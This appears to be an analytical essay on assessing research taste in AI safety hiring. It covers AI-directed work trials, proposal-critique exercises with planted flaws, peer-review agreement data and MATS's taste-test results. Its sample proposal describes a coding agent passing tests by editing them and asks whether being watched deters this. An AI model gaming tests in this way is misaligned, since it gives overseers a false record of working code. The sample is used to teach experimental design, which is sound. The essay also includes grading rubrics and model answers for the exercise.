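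*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) suggests that models also remain behind researchers in judging which safety research is worth doing. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The case for hiring people for their judgment is therefore strongest in areas that TasteVal doesn't test.

### Tests in which people direct AI agents

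Employers already use related formats. The software company Applied Intuition keeps a 45-minute coding task without AI and has redesigned its onsite interview around working with AI (*Hiring Engineers for the Age of Agents*). The redesigned interview shows how well an engineer works with AI, but it doesn't separate judgment from coding. Yong and Joseph, a former Astra fellow and a programme manager at Constellation, describe research brainstorms, questions about neglected problems and detailed discussions of past work in their guide to AI safety interviews. In a brainstorm, a candidate may have to design a test for deception on the spot, but nobody runs the test, so the interviewer never sees how the candidate reacts to a surprising result.

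The best evidence that directing AI agents can measure something stable about a person comes from leadership research. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six teams of people and six teams of AI agents through puzzles in which each follower held clues that the leader lacked. Leaders' scores with human teams and with AI teams correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after a correction for measurement error. With the effects of intelligence, typing speed and skill at solving such puzzles alone removed, the correlation was still 0.52, or 0.69 corrected.

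The gap between 0.67 and 0.81 implies a reliability of about 0.83 for a set of six puzzles. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single puzzle would have a reliability of about 0.44, so much of the precision in the leaders' scores comes from averaging over several puzzles. An expert who does one long TasteVal task doesn't get that benefit. The two halves of the experiment also used the same kind of puzzle, and nobody has yet linked the scores to leadership in a real job. A research trial would have to predict something much less similar to the test.

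Skill at directing agents can also distort a test of taste, since someone may have an excellent idea and describe it badly. In the best human runs, the TasteVal monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for vagueness. They became 69% less frequent between the first and last ten GPU hours, so the experts seem to have learned the format.

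Differences between people may also shrink when an agent does the work. Anthropic studied coding sessions with its own model and found that people with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often, but the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. The study defined success as accomplishing what the user set out to do, so it can't show whether experts chose better goals. The results do suggest that a trial with a fixed Coder might separate novices from everyone else more easily than good researchers from very good ones.

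### A one-day version

A selector could fit a smaller trial into a paid eight-hour day. Candidates would start with an unscored practice round of about 45 minutes to learn how much detail the Coder needs. They would then do two tasks of about three hours each. The first would have a visible score. The second would have a hidden scoring rule and a planted flaw, such as Ana's difference in prompt length, so that candidates have to work out what to measure and which results to distrust.

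The experiments would have to be short. The TasteVal experts proposed about one experiment per hour and a half of work, which would allow only about four in six hours. If each experiment finished in ten minutes, a candidate might run eight or more per task. Before each one, the candidate would write a sentence on what they would do after a good result and after a bad one. Two researchers who hadn't seen the scores would read the log and rate the decisions separately. The other half of the assessment would be the final score, compared with earlier runs by several researchers.

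At TasteVal's rates, each candidate would cost $952 in pay and $15 for six GPU hours, plus the cost of the AI agents. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours building each task, and a selector would have to build new tasks whenever the old ones leaked.

Shortening the trial may do less harm than expected. When Jaffe and Sherburn looked only at the first five GPU hours of each run, the ranking of the models correlated at 0.94 with the ranking after 40 hours. But those models ranged from GPT-4, at 0.03, to Opus 5.5, so almost any test would put them in roughly the right order. Shortlisted candidates are much closer in ability. A short trial also can't show whether a candidate keeps improving late in a project, which was one of the differences between newer and older models.

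Having only two tasks is a more serious weakness. Opus 5.5's interval extends by a factor of about two in each direction, even though it had six attempts at each of seven tasks, and most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, using two would widen the factor to about 3.5, giving an interval from roughly 0.7 to 8. Candidates who do the same two tasks share part of this error, so comparing them is easier than the calculation implies. Even so, a candidate who once worked on multilingual data would have a large advantage on the sample task, and a selector could easily mistake that advantage for taste.

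The quick feedback is also unlike much alignment work. A candidate who gets a clear score every ten minutes can succeed by trying things and keeping what helps. Someone studying whether a model would deceive its developers may get an ambiguous result after two months, and has to decide whether it means anything. Hiding the scoring rule makes the feedback less clear, as it often is in real research, but a trial that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce the long wait.

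Perhaps the hardest problem is candidates who consult a model. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test in code optimisation that more than 1,000 applicants to Anthropic completed, and warns that a test which separates people well today may be useless once a new model can solve it. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved a new take-home challenge almost at the first attempt, and recommends interviews that depend on prioritisation, taste and communication instead. TasteVal's results make that advice seem riskier, because Opus 5.5 already beats the best experts at one part of taste. Someone who took the one-day trial at home and passed on a model's suggestions would look like an outstanding researcher. MATS has met this problem in its written taste test. Its *Does the research-taste work test predict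 rankings?* lists "Cheated", for misuse of AI tools, as one of the possible results.

A selector could hold the trial on site and allow no AI except the Coder. That measures the candidate's own judgment, but under conditions the candidate will never work in. Alternatively, the selector could give everyone the same model and also run it alone several times on each task. A candidate would then have to beat the model's usual result by more than its run-to-run noise. This is closer to the job, but a person may add little to a strong model, and detecting that contribution would take many more tasks than fit into a day. For a one-day trial, the supervised, on-site version is more practical.

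## Critiques of research proposals, and how far experts agree

A selector who can't give every candidate a programmer can instead ask candidates to judge experiments that other people have proposed. Each candidate reads some short proposals and either ranks them or writes down what is wrong with them. Nobody has to write code, so Ben's crashing scripts wouldn't count against him, and a candidate can get through a dozen proposals in an hour or two.

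Selectors still need an answer key. If candidates rank proposals, selectors can compare their rankings with those of experienced researchers. Written critiques need a rubric, which lists the points a good answer makes and what each is worth. Selectors can also plant a flaw by changing one detail of a sound design so that the experiment no longer supports its conclusion, then see which candidates notice.

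Ranking projects tests a part of taste that TasteVal doesn't, because deciding which of several projects deserves four months of work is close to choosing a problem. Finding a planted flaw tests only whether the candidate understands experimental design. A candidate can do well at both tasks without ever having a good idea of their own.

### A proposal with a hidden confound

A confound is an extra difference between the groups in an experiment that could explain the result. Suppose candidates get 20 minutes to criticise this invented proposal:

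> A coding agent sometimes passes its tests by editing them instead of fixing the program. We want to know whether it does this less when it believes someone is watching. We will randomly assign each of 400 programming tasks to one of two prompts. The first is "Complete the task." The second is "Complete the task. A reviewer will check that you did so without editing the tests." If the agent edits the tests less often under the second prompt, we will conclude that oversight deters cheating.

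The second prompt also tells the agent that editing the tests is against the rules, so cheating might fall even if the reviewer makes no difference to the agent's behavior. The random assignment and the number of tasks make the design look careful despite this flaw. The selector gives two marks for finding the flaw, two for explaining how it could produce the result, two for a change that would fix it, and one for putting it ahead of lesser problems.

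A weak critique might read: "One agent isn't enough to generalise from. The team should test several, report confidence intervals and check that the tasks are realistic." It scores 0 out of 7 because the advice, though reasonable, would apply to almost any evaluation. Running the same two prompts on ten agents would also repeat the mistake with each one.

A fair critique might read: "The second prompt is longer and mentions the tests, so the comparison isn't clean. The team should make the prompts more similar and also try more agents." It gets 3 marks, 2 for finding the flaw and 1 for half a solution. The candidate never says why mentioning the tests would reduce cheating.

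A strong critique, one that gets all 7 points, might read: "Only the second prompt forbids editing the tests. An agent that follows rules whether or not anyone checks would produce the predicted result. I would add a third prompt that forbids editing the tests but mentions no reviewer. Adding it matters more than adding agents or tasks. If cheating falls just as much, the reviewer made no difference."

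The selector should include some proposals without a planted flaw, and take off marks when candidates condemn them. Otherwise the safest strategy is to object to everything. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 1,099 proposals reconstructed from real conference submissions. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, GPT-5.4 caught all the weak proposals, but only because it rejected every proposal.

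### How Baig and colleagues built an answer key

The coding proposal has a right answer because its author planted the flaw. Judging which of two sound proposals is more worth doing is a matter of opinion, so an answer key can only record what experts think. Baig and colleagues measured how far experts agree when they built TASTE, a test of whether AI models can judge safety research.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. One prompt was a question about what research would help when defences against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks but fail in real use. To keep Claude's proposals realistic, Baig and colleagues derived most of the prompts from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and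 AISI had written for a fellowship.

Four researchers judged each set of three proposals. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical language model's idea, to 5, for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. They spent about ten minutes per proposal. For every five sets, they worked alone for 90 minutes, discussed disagreements with a partner for 60 minutes, and then revised their scores.

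Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the conversation. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Judgments | Agreement with researchers outside the pair | Comparisons, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
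| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |

Working alone, these researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Range restriction probably explains some of this. For each prompt, models had already cut 80 drafts to three, partly on quality, so those three were likely closer in quality than proposals in an ordinary pile.

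After discussion, agreement across all judgments fell from 53% to 49%. It rose only among judgments that researchers felt sure of, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues argue that talking added information, because averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave only 57% agreement. That may be right, but the rise is based on 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, and a nine-point gap could easily be chance in samples that small.

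Filtering more certainly raises agreement, because it removes hard cases. Suppose that in four pairs out of ten one proposal is plainly better and researchers agree 90% of the time, while in the other six they agree only half the time, as they would by chance. Overall agreement is 66%. Removing those six pairs raises it to 90%, although nobody's judgment has improved. Researchers tend to feel confident and give scores far apart when one proposal is plainly better, so both of Baig and colleagues' filters select easy pairs.

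For the final key, they kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, 40 of which included the same proposal. They limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

Estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%. Most of the pairs join proposals from different prompts, and often no single outside researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues sometimes compared one outsider's score for the first proposal with a different outsider's score for the second. If one of them scores more harshly than the other, the comparison can reverse a preference that both share. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

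Selectors can legitimately use an answer key made up of easy cases. A candidate who misses differences that are obvious to experts probably has poor judgment, and an examiner gains nothing by marking people on questions whose answers are effectively random. But the 77% figure doesn't apply to the close calls that make up much of a researcher's work, and a high score on easy cases doesn't show that a candidate would make those calls well.

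The key also depends heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied the verdict for 38 of the 92 pairs. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a candidate with an unusual opinion of one of them could lose ten marks. Without those four proposals, 52 pairs remain and agreement is about 70%.

Short ranking tests are also imprecise. Suppose one candidate would match the key on 77% of pairs in the long run and another on 70%. Over 20 independent pairs, the weaker candidate has about a 31% chance of scoring higher, counting ties as half. Reducing that to 5% would take roughly 210 pairs.

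### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of the table lists some possible remedies.

| Main cause | Share | What a selector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Ask candidates to state their expectations |
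| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | State the weights |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Edit the text and allow more time |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Attach a summary of it |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | Rewrite it |
| Uncertainty about how well a proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% | Settle this in the instructions |
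| Other | 19% | |

Misreading, missing background, confusing text and unclear instructions make up 37% of the disagreements. A selector can deal with most of these problems by careful editing, and a summary of earlier work also makes the test fairer to outsiders. If all of those disagreements were resolved, agreement would rise from 53% to about 70%. That estimate is optimistic, because two people who have read a proposal properly may still disagree about it.

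The two largest causes of disagreement are harder to remove without spoiling the test. If the instructions make importance half the score, candidates will agree more, but the selector no longer learns what they would have thought important. Expectations about results are an even bigger part of taste. A researcher who correctly expects a technique to fail will avoid proposals that depend on it. If two experts expect different results, they can't both be right, but the selector won't know which one is until somebody runs the experiment.

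### Agreement in peer review

Low agreement like that in TASTE also occurs outside AI safety. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1%. About half the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) would have been rejected by the other.

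Many of these papers were borderline. The disagreement falls to 16.0% if a reluctant acceptance and a rejection count as consistent. Even so, when the organisers showed the chairs of disputed papers the other committee's reviews, the chairs stood by the original decision in 45% of responses, preferred the other decision in only 7%, and called the paper borderline in 48%.

Grant reviewers are a closer comparison because they judge plans instead of finished papers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, a funder would need to average the scores of 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

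These figures can be converted to TASTE's scale. If two judges' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, they will prefer the same one of two randomly chosen proposals with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. Single grant reviewers would therefore agree on 56% to 59% of pairs, only slightly more than individual safety researchers did. The two NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at 0.586, which implies 70% agreement, but each committee usually had at least three reviewers per paper.

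Recruiting more eminent markers may not improve agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers with specialist knowledge of an application disagreed about 15% more, though they had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice more to argue about, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Training the markers may not help much either, since stable habits such as harshness explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application.

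Discussion can also create agreement without making the verdicts more reliable. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a reconstruction of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Baig and colleagues avoided mistaking this kind of agreement for reliability, because they compared each researcher with people outside the conversation. A selector whose two markers confer before settling on a score lacks that check, and should record their independent scores first.

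Reviewers seem to find it easier to recognise bad research than to pick the best. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on the fundability of 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Chance explains some of that difference, because when most applications fail, two reviewers will often agree on failure by chance. The NeurIPS results show the same pattern after allowing for chance. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That agreement was just 8% better than random, compared with 35% better at the normal acceptance rate.

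A proposal exercise is therefore likely to work better for rejecting candidates who miss serious problems than for finding the best of twenty good ones.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

A panel could agree perfectly and still be wrong about which ideas will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers each carry out one idea for a new way of prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher got a randomly chosen idea on a topic they knew. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing who had written the ideas.

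Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average overall score of 5.38 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.60. After the experiments, the averages were 3.41 for the AI's ideas and 3.97 for the human ones. The AI's scores fell significantly more, but the final difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

The correlations matter more for anyone who wants to use expert ratings as an answer key. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI's. An idea's rating was almost no help in predicting how reviewers would rate the finished project. But with only 19 human ideas, the 95% interval around 0.16 runs from about −0.32 to 0.57, so the early ratings may have had moderate predictive value that the study was too small to detect. The later scores are also opinions, and they partly depend on how well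 each researcher carried out the project.

The reviewers' comments suggest what went wrong. Before execution, they often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting success would be. Afterwards they checked whether it had beaten a simple alternative, and noticed missing comparisons and high costs that they had overlooked in the plan. One AI idea won praise for a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation.

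A better exercise would direct candidates to these points by asking, for example, what the simplest competing method is, what the team will cut when money runs short, and what it will have learned if the method fails. Selectors could also use proposals for completed studies, base the answer key on the results, and hide those results from candidates. They would need several results for each judgment they want to test, because a sensible experiment can fail through bad luck.

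### AI graders and candidates who use AI

TASTE suggests that selectors shouldn't let a language model decide which proposals are best, though they will want to use one to mark critiques because marking takes experts' time. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 58%, Claude Opus 5 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and only Fable 5 was distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues tested models released up to July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

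The comparison with 77% for people is somewhat unfair to the models because the researchers, unlike the models, had talked the proposals over with a colleague. One researcher judging alone might not do much better than Fable 5.

The models also made errors that would matter in marking. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points on average. When both proposals answered the same prompt, models put too much weight on how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points on average, though there were only 18.

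Absolute verdicts are also unstable. Ho and colleagues found that 12 models approved 74% of weak proposals under ordinary instructions. Under strict instructions, the models approved 20% of weak proposals but recognised only 36% of good ones. Rewording an AI grader's instructions could therefore double or halve the number of candidates who pass.

Models do much better when a proposal contains a definite mistake. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with a planted flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Confounded comparisons, like the one in the coding proposal, made up 20.5% of the flaws. Over 1,858 pairs, Fable 5 and Opus 5 picked the sound version 86–88% of the time, or 78–79% if they had to be right whichever version was shown first. The team had kept only the harder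 pairs, removing those that a panel of models found easy.

An AI grader with the answer key has an even simpler job, because it only has to decide whether a candidate's critique describes the flaw that the selector planted. Ebadian and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a description of each flaw and asked whether another model's explanation had identified the flaw fully, partly or not at all. A selector could grade candidates' critiques the same way, as long as researchers check a sample of the verdicts and read every critique that raises a serious problem missing from the key.

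The same ability makes it easy to cheat on exercises with planted flaws. A candidate who shows an AI model the coding proposal has a good chance of getting the strong critique back within a minute. Finding a flaw is harder without a sound version to compare the proposal with. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned the inserted error in only 27% of 115 papers, but it ran on a small model, and candidates can use much stronger ones. The ranking exercise is safer for now, because a candidate who copied Fable 5's choices would get about 60%.

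AI help is also hard to spot when candidates write their own proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, their favourites out of 40, in the selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. A selector who can't supervise the exercise could hold a ten-minute conversation afterwards, in which the candidate defends their answer and responds to a change in the design.

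### Rewarding agreement with the graders

The main objection to these exercises is that they select people who think like the graders. TASTE provides a small example of this, in which Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66% when Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings. They read the models' explanations and found that models often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. A candidate who has read a team's papers could do the same and appear to have excellent taste. Christian Szegedy might have failed such an exercise, because everybody thought his best ideas were useless.

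Planting flaws in a proposal partly solves this problem, because the flaws are there whether or not the graders like research on oversight. In the coding proposal, the confound is that the second prompt forbids editing the tests, and a candidate who considers the whole project pointless can still find it. But people have to check that each planted flaw is a real one. When graduate-level reviewers examined a sample of Ebadian and colleagues' pairs, they judged about 86% of them valid. If a selector used such pairs unchecked, roughly one question in seven would penalise candidates for correct answers. The remedy is to have several researchers take the test first and discard any question on which good reasons support different answers.

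That trial would also show how much to expect of candidates. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended acceptance. Missing one planted flaw is therefore weak evidence against a candidate, and a selector should use perhaps eight or ten. The models' mistakes are a good guide to writing flaws that are hard to spot. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often preferred the flawed version because it was more detailed, openly disclosed its weakness or followed common practice, and people may well be misled in the same ways.

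Scoring the reasons helps with exercises that have no planted flaw. A candidate might rank the panel's favourite proposal last because an easier experiment would answer the same question. If the easier experiment would work, they deserve full marks. Scoring reasons this way requires a fixed marking rule. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes an investigator who was surprised that reviewers, though individually consistent, differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. The 7-point scheme for the coding proposal removes some of the marker's freedom by setting in advance what each part of an answer is worth.

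Neither remedy helps much with judgments of importance. A flawless experiment can address a question that nobody needs answered, and assessors can check a candidate's judgment of importance only against the opinions of experienced researchers, including any mistakes the whole field shares. A selector can at least look separately at candidates who give strong reasons for unpopular rankings. A researcher from outside the panel could read those answers without seeing the marks, and the candidate could get an interview even if their total falls below the cutoff.

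## A short written test of judgment, and its results

MATS has given a similar written exercise to hundreds of real applicants. In its summer 2026 round, it offered the empirical track a test in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, known as the nanobot scenario. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, each applicant got a score for each of two parts, a final score, and usually one of four tier labels, from "exceeds expectations" to "below expectations". No other selector seems to have published results from a taste test of real candidates.

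### What applicants had to do

MATS doesn't seem to have published the scenario, questions, marking scheme or time limit, or said whether people or language models marked the answers. Secrecy makes sense if MATS wants to reuse the test, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a good answer needed judgment or mostly careful reading.

The fullest public description covers the version MATS used in the next round. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a successful applicant describes spending about 90 minutes on a fictional scenario involving AI, mostly thinking of hypotheses and prioritizing follow-ups. The applicant thought the aim was to see who could reason well without being overconfident or giving weight to irrelevant details, and found little to prepare for. The nanobot test may have required something different.

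An invented example shows how such a question can have better and worse answers. A company's AI research assistant has started making up references. The team thinks there is a 50% chance that new training data caused this, a 30% chance that a change to the prompt did, and a 20% chance that a search tool broke. Checking the data takes ten hours, the prompt one hour and the tool two. Checking the causes from most to least likely takes 10.9 hours on average to confirm the right one. Starting with the prompt, then the tool, then the data takes 7.4 hours. The quickest order on average ranks each check by its chance of finding the cause divided by the hours it takes, highest first, as long as there is only one cause and the team confirms it before fixing anything.

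In a real test, candidates would have to list the causes and estimate their rough odds themselves, which is much of the judgment being tested. A fictional setting also reduces the advantage of having read the right papers, which should help outsiders. But it leaves out some of what experienced researchers know, such as which techniques usually fail. Like TasteVal, the test also doesn't measure how well candidates choose problems.

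### How closely the scores matched mentors' choices

Each mentor team could choose whether to use the test. Of the applicants who reached the mentor teams, 393 (about half) got a final score, and mentors ranked 103 of those 393. The final score predicted which applicants mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.634 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.694), so a ranked applicant would outscore an unranked one about 63% of the time.

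The scores of ranked and unranked applicants overlapped a lot. Ranked applicants averaged 54.2 and unranked applicants 50.4, according to MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. A quarter of the unranked applicants scored above 55.2, higher than the ranked applicants' median of 54.1.

For the same 393 people, the composite score, which is based on an applicant's whole file, had an AUC of 0.624, so one short exercise did about as well. The comparison is slightly biased against the composite, because MATS had already filtered these applicants on it but not on the taste test.

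Scores on the test and the composite were almost uncorrelated (0.03). MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that using both together raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669. This gain of 0.045 could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.095. MATS concludes that no single addition improves substantially on the composite, but the gain is close to the most that a predictor this weak could be expected to add. If scores are normally distributed, two unrelated predictors with AUCs of 0.634 and 0.624 should reach about 0.68 together. Adding the score from a standard coding test raised the AUC by only 0.011.

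Half of the composite is a grade for research skills, so if people learn taste by doing research, those with stronger research records should have done at least somewhat better on a test of taste. The correlation of 0.03 may therefore mean that the scenario mainly tested general reasoning, rather than taste that the composite misses. Range restriction may also have hidden a modest relation. If the correlation among all applicants were 0.2, and composite scores were half as spread out among the test-takers, the correlation among test-takers would be about 0.1, which a sample of this size can't clearly distinguish from 0.03.

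### What the tiers would do as a cutoff

The tier labels are easier to use than the scores. In the table, "taken further" means at least one mentor team invited the applicant to an interview or work test, sent them the Anthropic and OpenAI take-home test, or ranked them.

| Tier | Applicants | Average score | Taken further | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 76% | 26 (47%) |
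| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 62% | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 55% | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 42% | 6 (12%) |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 42% | 3 (12%) |

The top and bottom tiers clearly differ. Allowing for sample size, the ranking rate is between 35% and 60% in the top tier and between 6% and 24% in the bottom one. The two middle tiers contain two thirds of the applicants, and the seven-point gap between them could be due to chance.

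The next table shows how many of the 103 ranked applicants each cutoff would have kept if MATS had used the tiers to decide who went on to the mentors, and how many a lottery with the same number of places would have kept on average. This comparison assumes that the mentors' eventual choices were right.

| Who goes on | Applicants | Ranked applicants kept | Kept by a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier only | 55 | 26 | 14 |
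| Top two tiers | 228 | 75 | 60 |
| Top three tiers | 319 | 94 | 84 |

Advancing only the top tier would have rejected three quarters of the people mentors wanted. Advancing the top two would have cut the mentors' reading by 42% and lost 28 ranked applicants, 15 fewer than a lottery would have lost. If the summer test also took 90 minutes, applicants spent about 590 hours on it in total, which is a lot of time to keep 15 more ranked applicants than a lottery would have kept. An overloaded selector might still find that acceptable. It would be more cautious to give people in the top tier a second look when the rest of their application is weak, and to reject nobody on the test alone.

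### How reliable the score is

MATS doesn't report having anyone take the test twice, but the correlation between applicants' scores on its two parts, 0.64, gives a rough estimate of its reliability. If the parts are equivalent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the whole test as 2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64), or about 0.78. That is respectable for a short written exercise, and it would allow a correlation of up to 0.88 with a perfectly measured criterion.

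Even with a reliability of 0.78, individual scores are imprecise. The tier averages alone imply that final scores have a standard deviation of at least 8.8 points, so the typical error in one person's score is at least 8.8 × √(1 − 0.78), or 4.1 points. An applicant whose true level was 53, the average for "meets expectations", would therefore score closer to the "near expectations" average about one time in five.

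The 0.78 also leaves out several sources of error. Applicants presumably did both parts in one sitting and on the same scenario. Misreading the setup or sleeping badly would have lowered both scores, and knowing about a similar problem would have raised both, but the calculation counts that luck as ability. A harsh marker who graded both parts, or an AI model that helped with both, would have the same effect. But if MATS meant the parts to test different skills, a correlation of 0.64 understates how consistently each part measures its own skill.

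The missing figure is the correlation between scores on two scenarios marked by different people. Judging by grant reviewers' scores, it could be much lower, since most of the disagreement Hesselberg and colleagues found came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. If scores on two scenarios correlated at 0.5, the ceiling would fall from 0.88 to 0.71.

MATS suggests cutting the test to one part. Part 1 alone matched the mentors' choices as well as the whole test did, with an AUC of 0.634, compared with 0.607 for Part 2. Dropping Part 2 would save time but lower the estimated reliability to 0.64. Using the saved time for a short second scenario would probably be better, because it would show whether people who reason well about one unfamiliar problem also reason well about another.

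### Why the match with mentors' choices is weak evidence

Test-takers had stronger applications than other people who reached the mentors. Their average composite was 2.68, compared with 2.25 for the others, and mentors ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the others. MATS infers that the AUC of 0.634 overstates how well the test would work for everyone, but the difference in composites doesn't support that inference. The AUC compares test-takers only with each other, and their composites were almost unrelated to their test scores.

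Who took the test could still distort the result in either direction. Mentors who care about taste were probably more likely to ask for the test, so the scores may match their choices better than they would match other mentors'. But if careless applicants skipped the test, and would have scored badly and not been ranked, including them would have made the scores match mentors' choices more closely.

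A more serious worry is that mentors may have seen the scores before ranking anyone. MATS writes that mentor teams "looked past the score" when there was evidence of AI misuse, which implies that they had the scores. If so, part of the AUC may reflect only how much mentors trusted the scores, since even a meaningless test would predict rankings if mentors believed in it.

The tier table offers a partial check. Among applicants whom mentors took further, they ranked 62% of the top tier and 41% of the other three tiers combined. If mentors had used the score only to choose whom to interview, it should have stopped mattering once they had met the candidates. The interviews and work tests may have confirmed the written test's results, or mentors may have gone back to the score when they made their lists. MATS could probably find out from data it already has, because many applicants applied to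 several mentor teams, only some of which used the test. If the scores also predict the choices of teams that never saw them, the test is measuring something that mentors notice for themselves.

The same round included a written test for the policy and governance tracks. Its results show that a short test doesn't necessarily match mentors' choices. The 16 ranked applicants and the 66 others had the same average score (3.2) and median (3.5). MATS's summary describes the ranked group's scores as visibly higher, but its own figures don't support that. With only 16 ranked applicants, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

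Even if mentors had seen nothing, a place on a mentor's list would still show whom the mentor chose, not how good the applicant's research was. MATS produced its analysis on 10 May 2026, as the fellowship was starting and before any mentor had rated the new fellows' research. The five-hour engineering test set by the Anthropic and OpenAI team would have been a more independent check. MATS compared results from that test with the composite and the coding test, but didn't report a comparison with the taste test.

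Mentors' rankings are also a noisy measure of applicants' quality. An excellent applicant can go unranked because they applied to the most popular teams, or because a mentor wanted someone with a particular background. The test may therefore measure judgment better than an AUC of 0.634 suggests, but the available data can't show whether this noise offsets the effect of mentors seeing the scores.

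### The applicants flagged for misusing AI

MATS labeled 24 of the 393 test-takers "Cheated" for misusing AI tools. Their average score of 64.2 was nearly the same as the top tier's. Without the label, most of them would presumably have joined the 55 people in that tier, and about three in ten of the highest scorers would have had improper help.

Mentors ranked three of the 24. MATS takes this as a sign that its labels worked, and they probably helped. But mentors also advanced ten of the 24, the same proportion as in the bottom tier, so the label can't have been an automatic disqualification. Some mentors may also have ignored it and found the rest of these applications unimpressive.

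The flagged applicants also make the test look weaker than it was for everyone else, because MATS included their high scores when it calculated the AUC. The tiers alone give an AUC of 0.60 with the flagged applicants counted in the top tier, and 0.63 without them. A similar correction to the full scores would put the AUC for unflagged applicants at about 0.66.

That correction covers only the people MATS caught, and MATS hasn't said how it caught them. Suppose it found two thirds of those who misused AI. Another 12 would be unflagged, and if they also scored around 64, they would make up about a fifth of the top tier. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection program judged at least one answer to be AI-written in 37% of 2,104 applications, compared with 6% flagged on the taste test. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the detector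 makes mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to polish their English, and many of those applicants never reached the test. But the gap makes it hard to assume that 24 was the full number.

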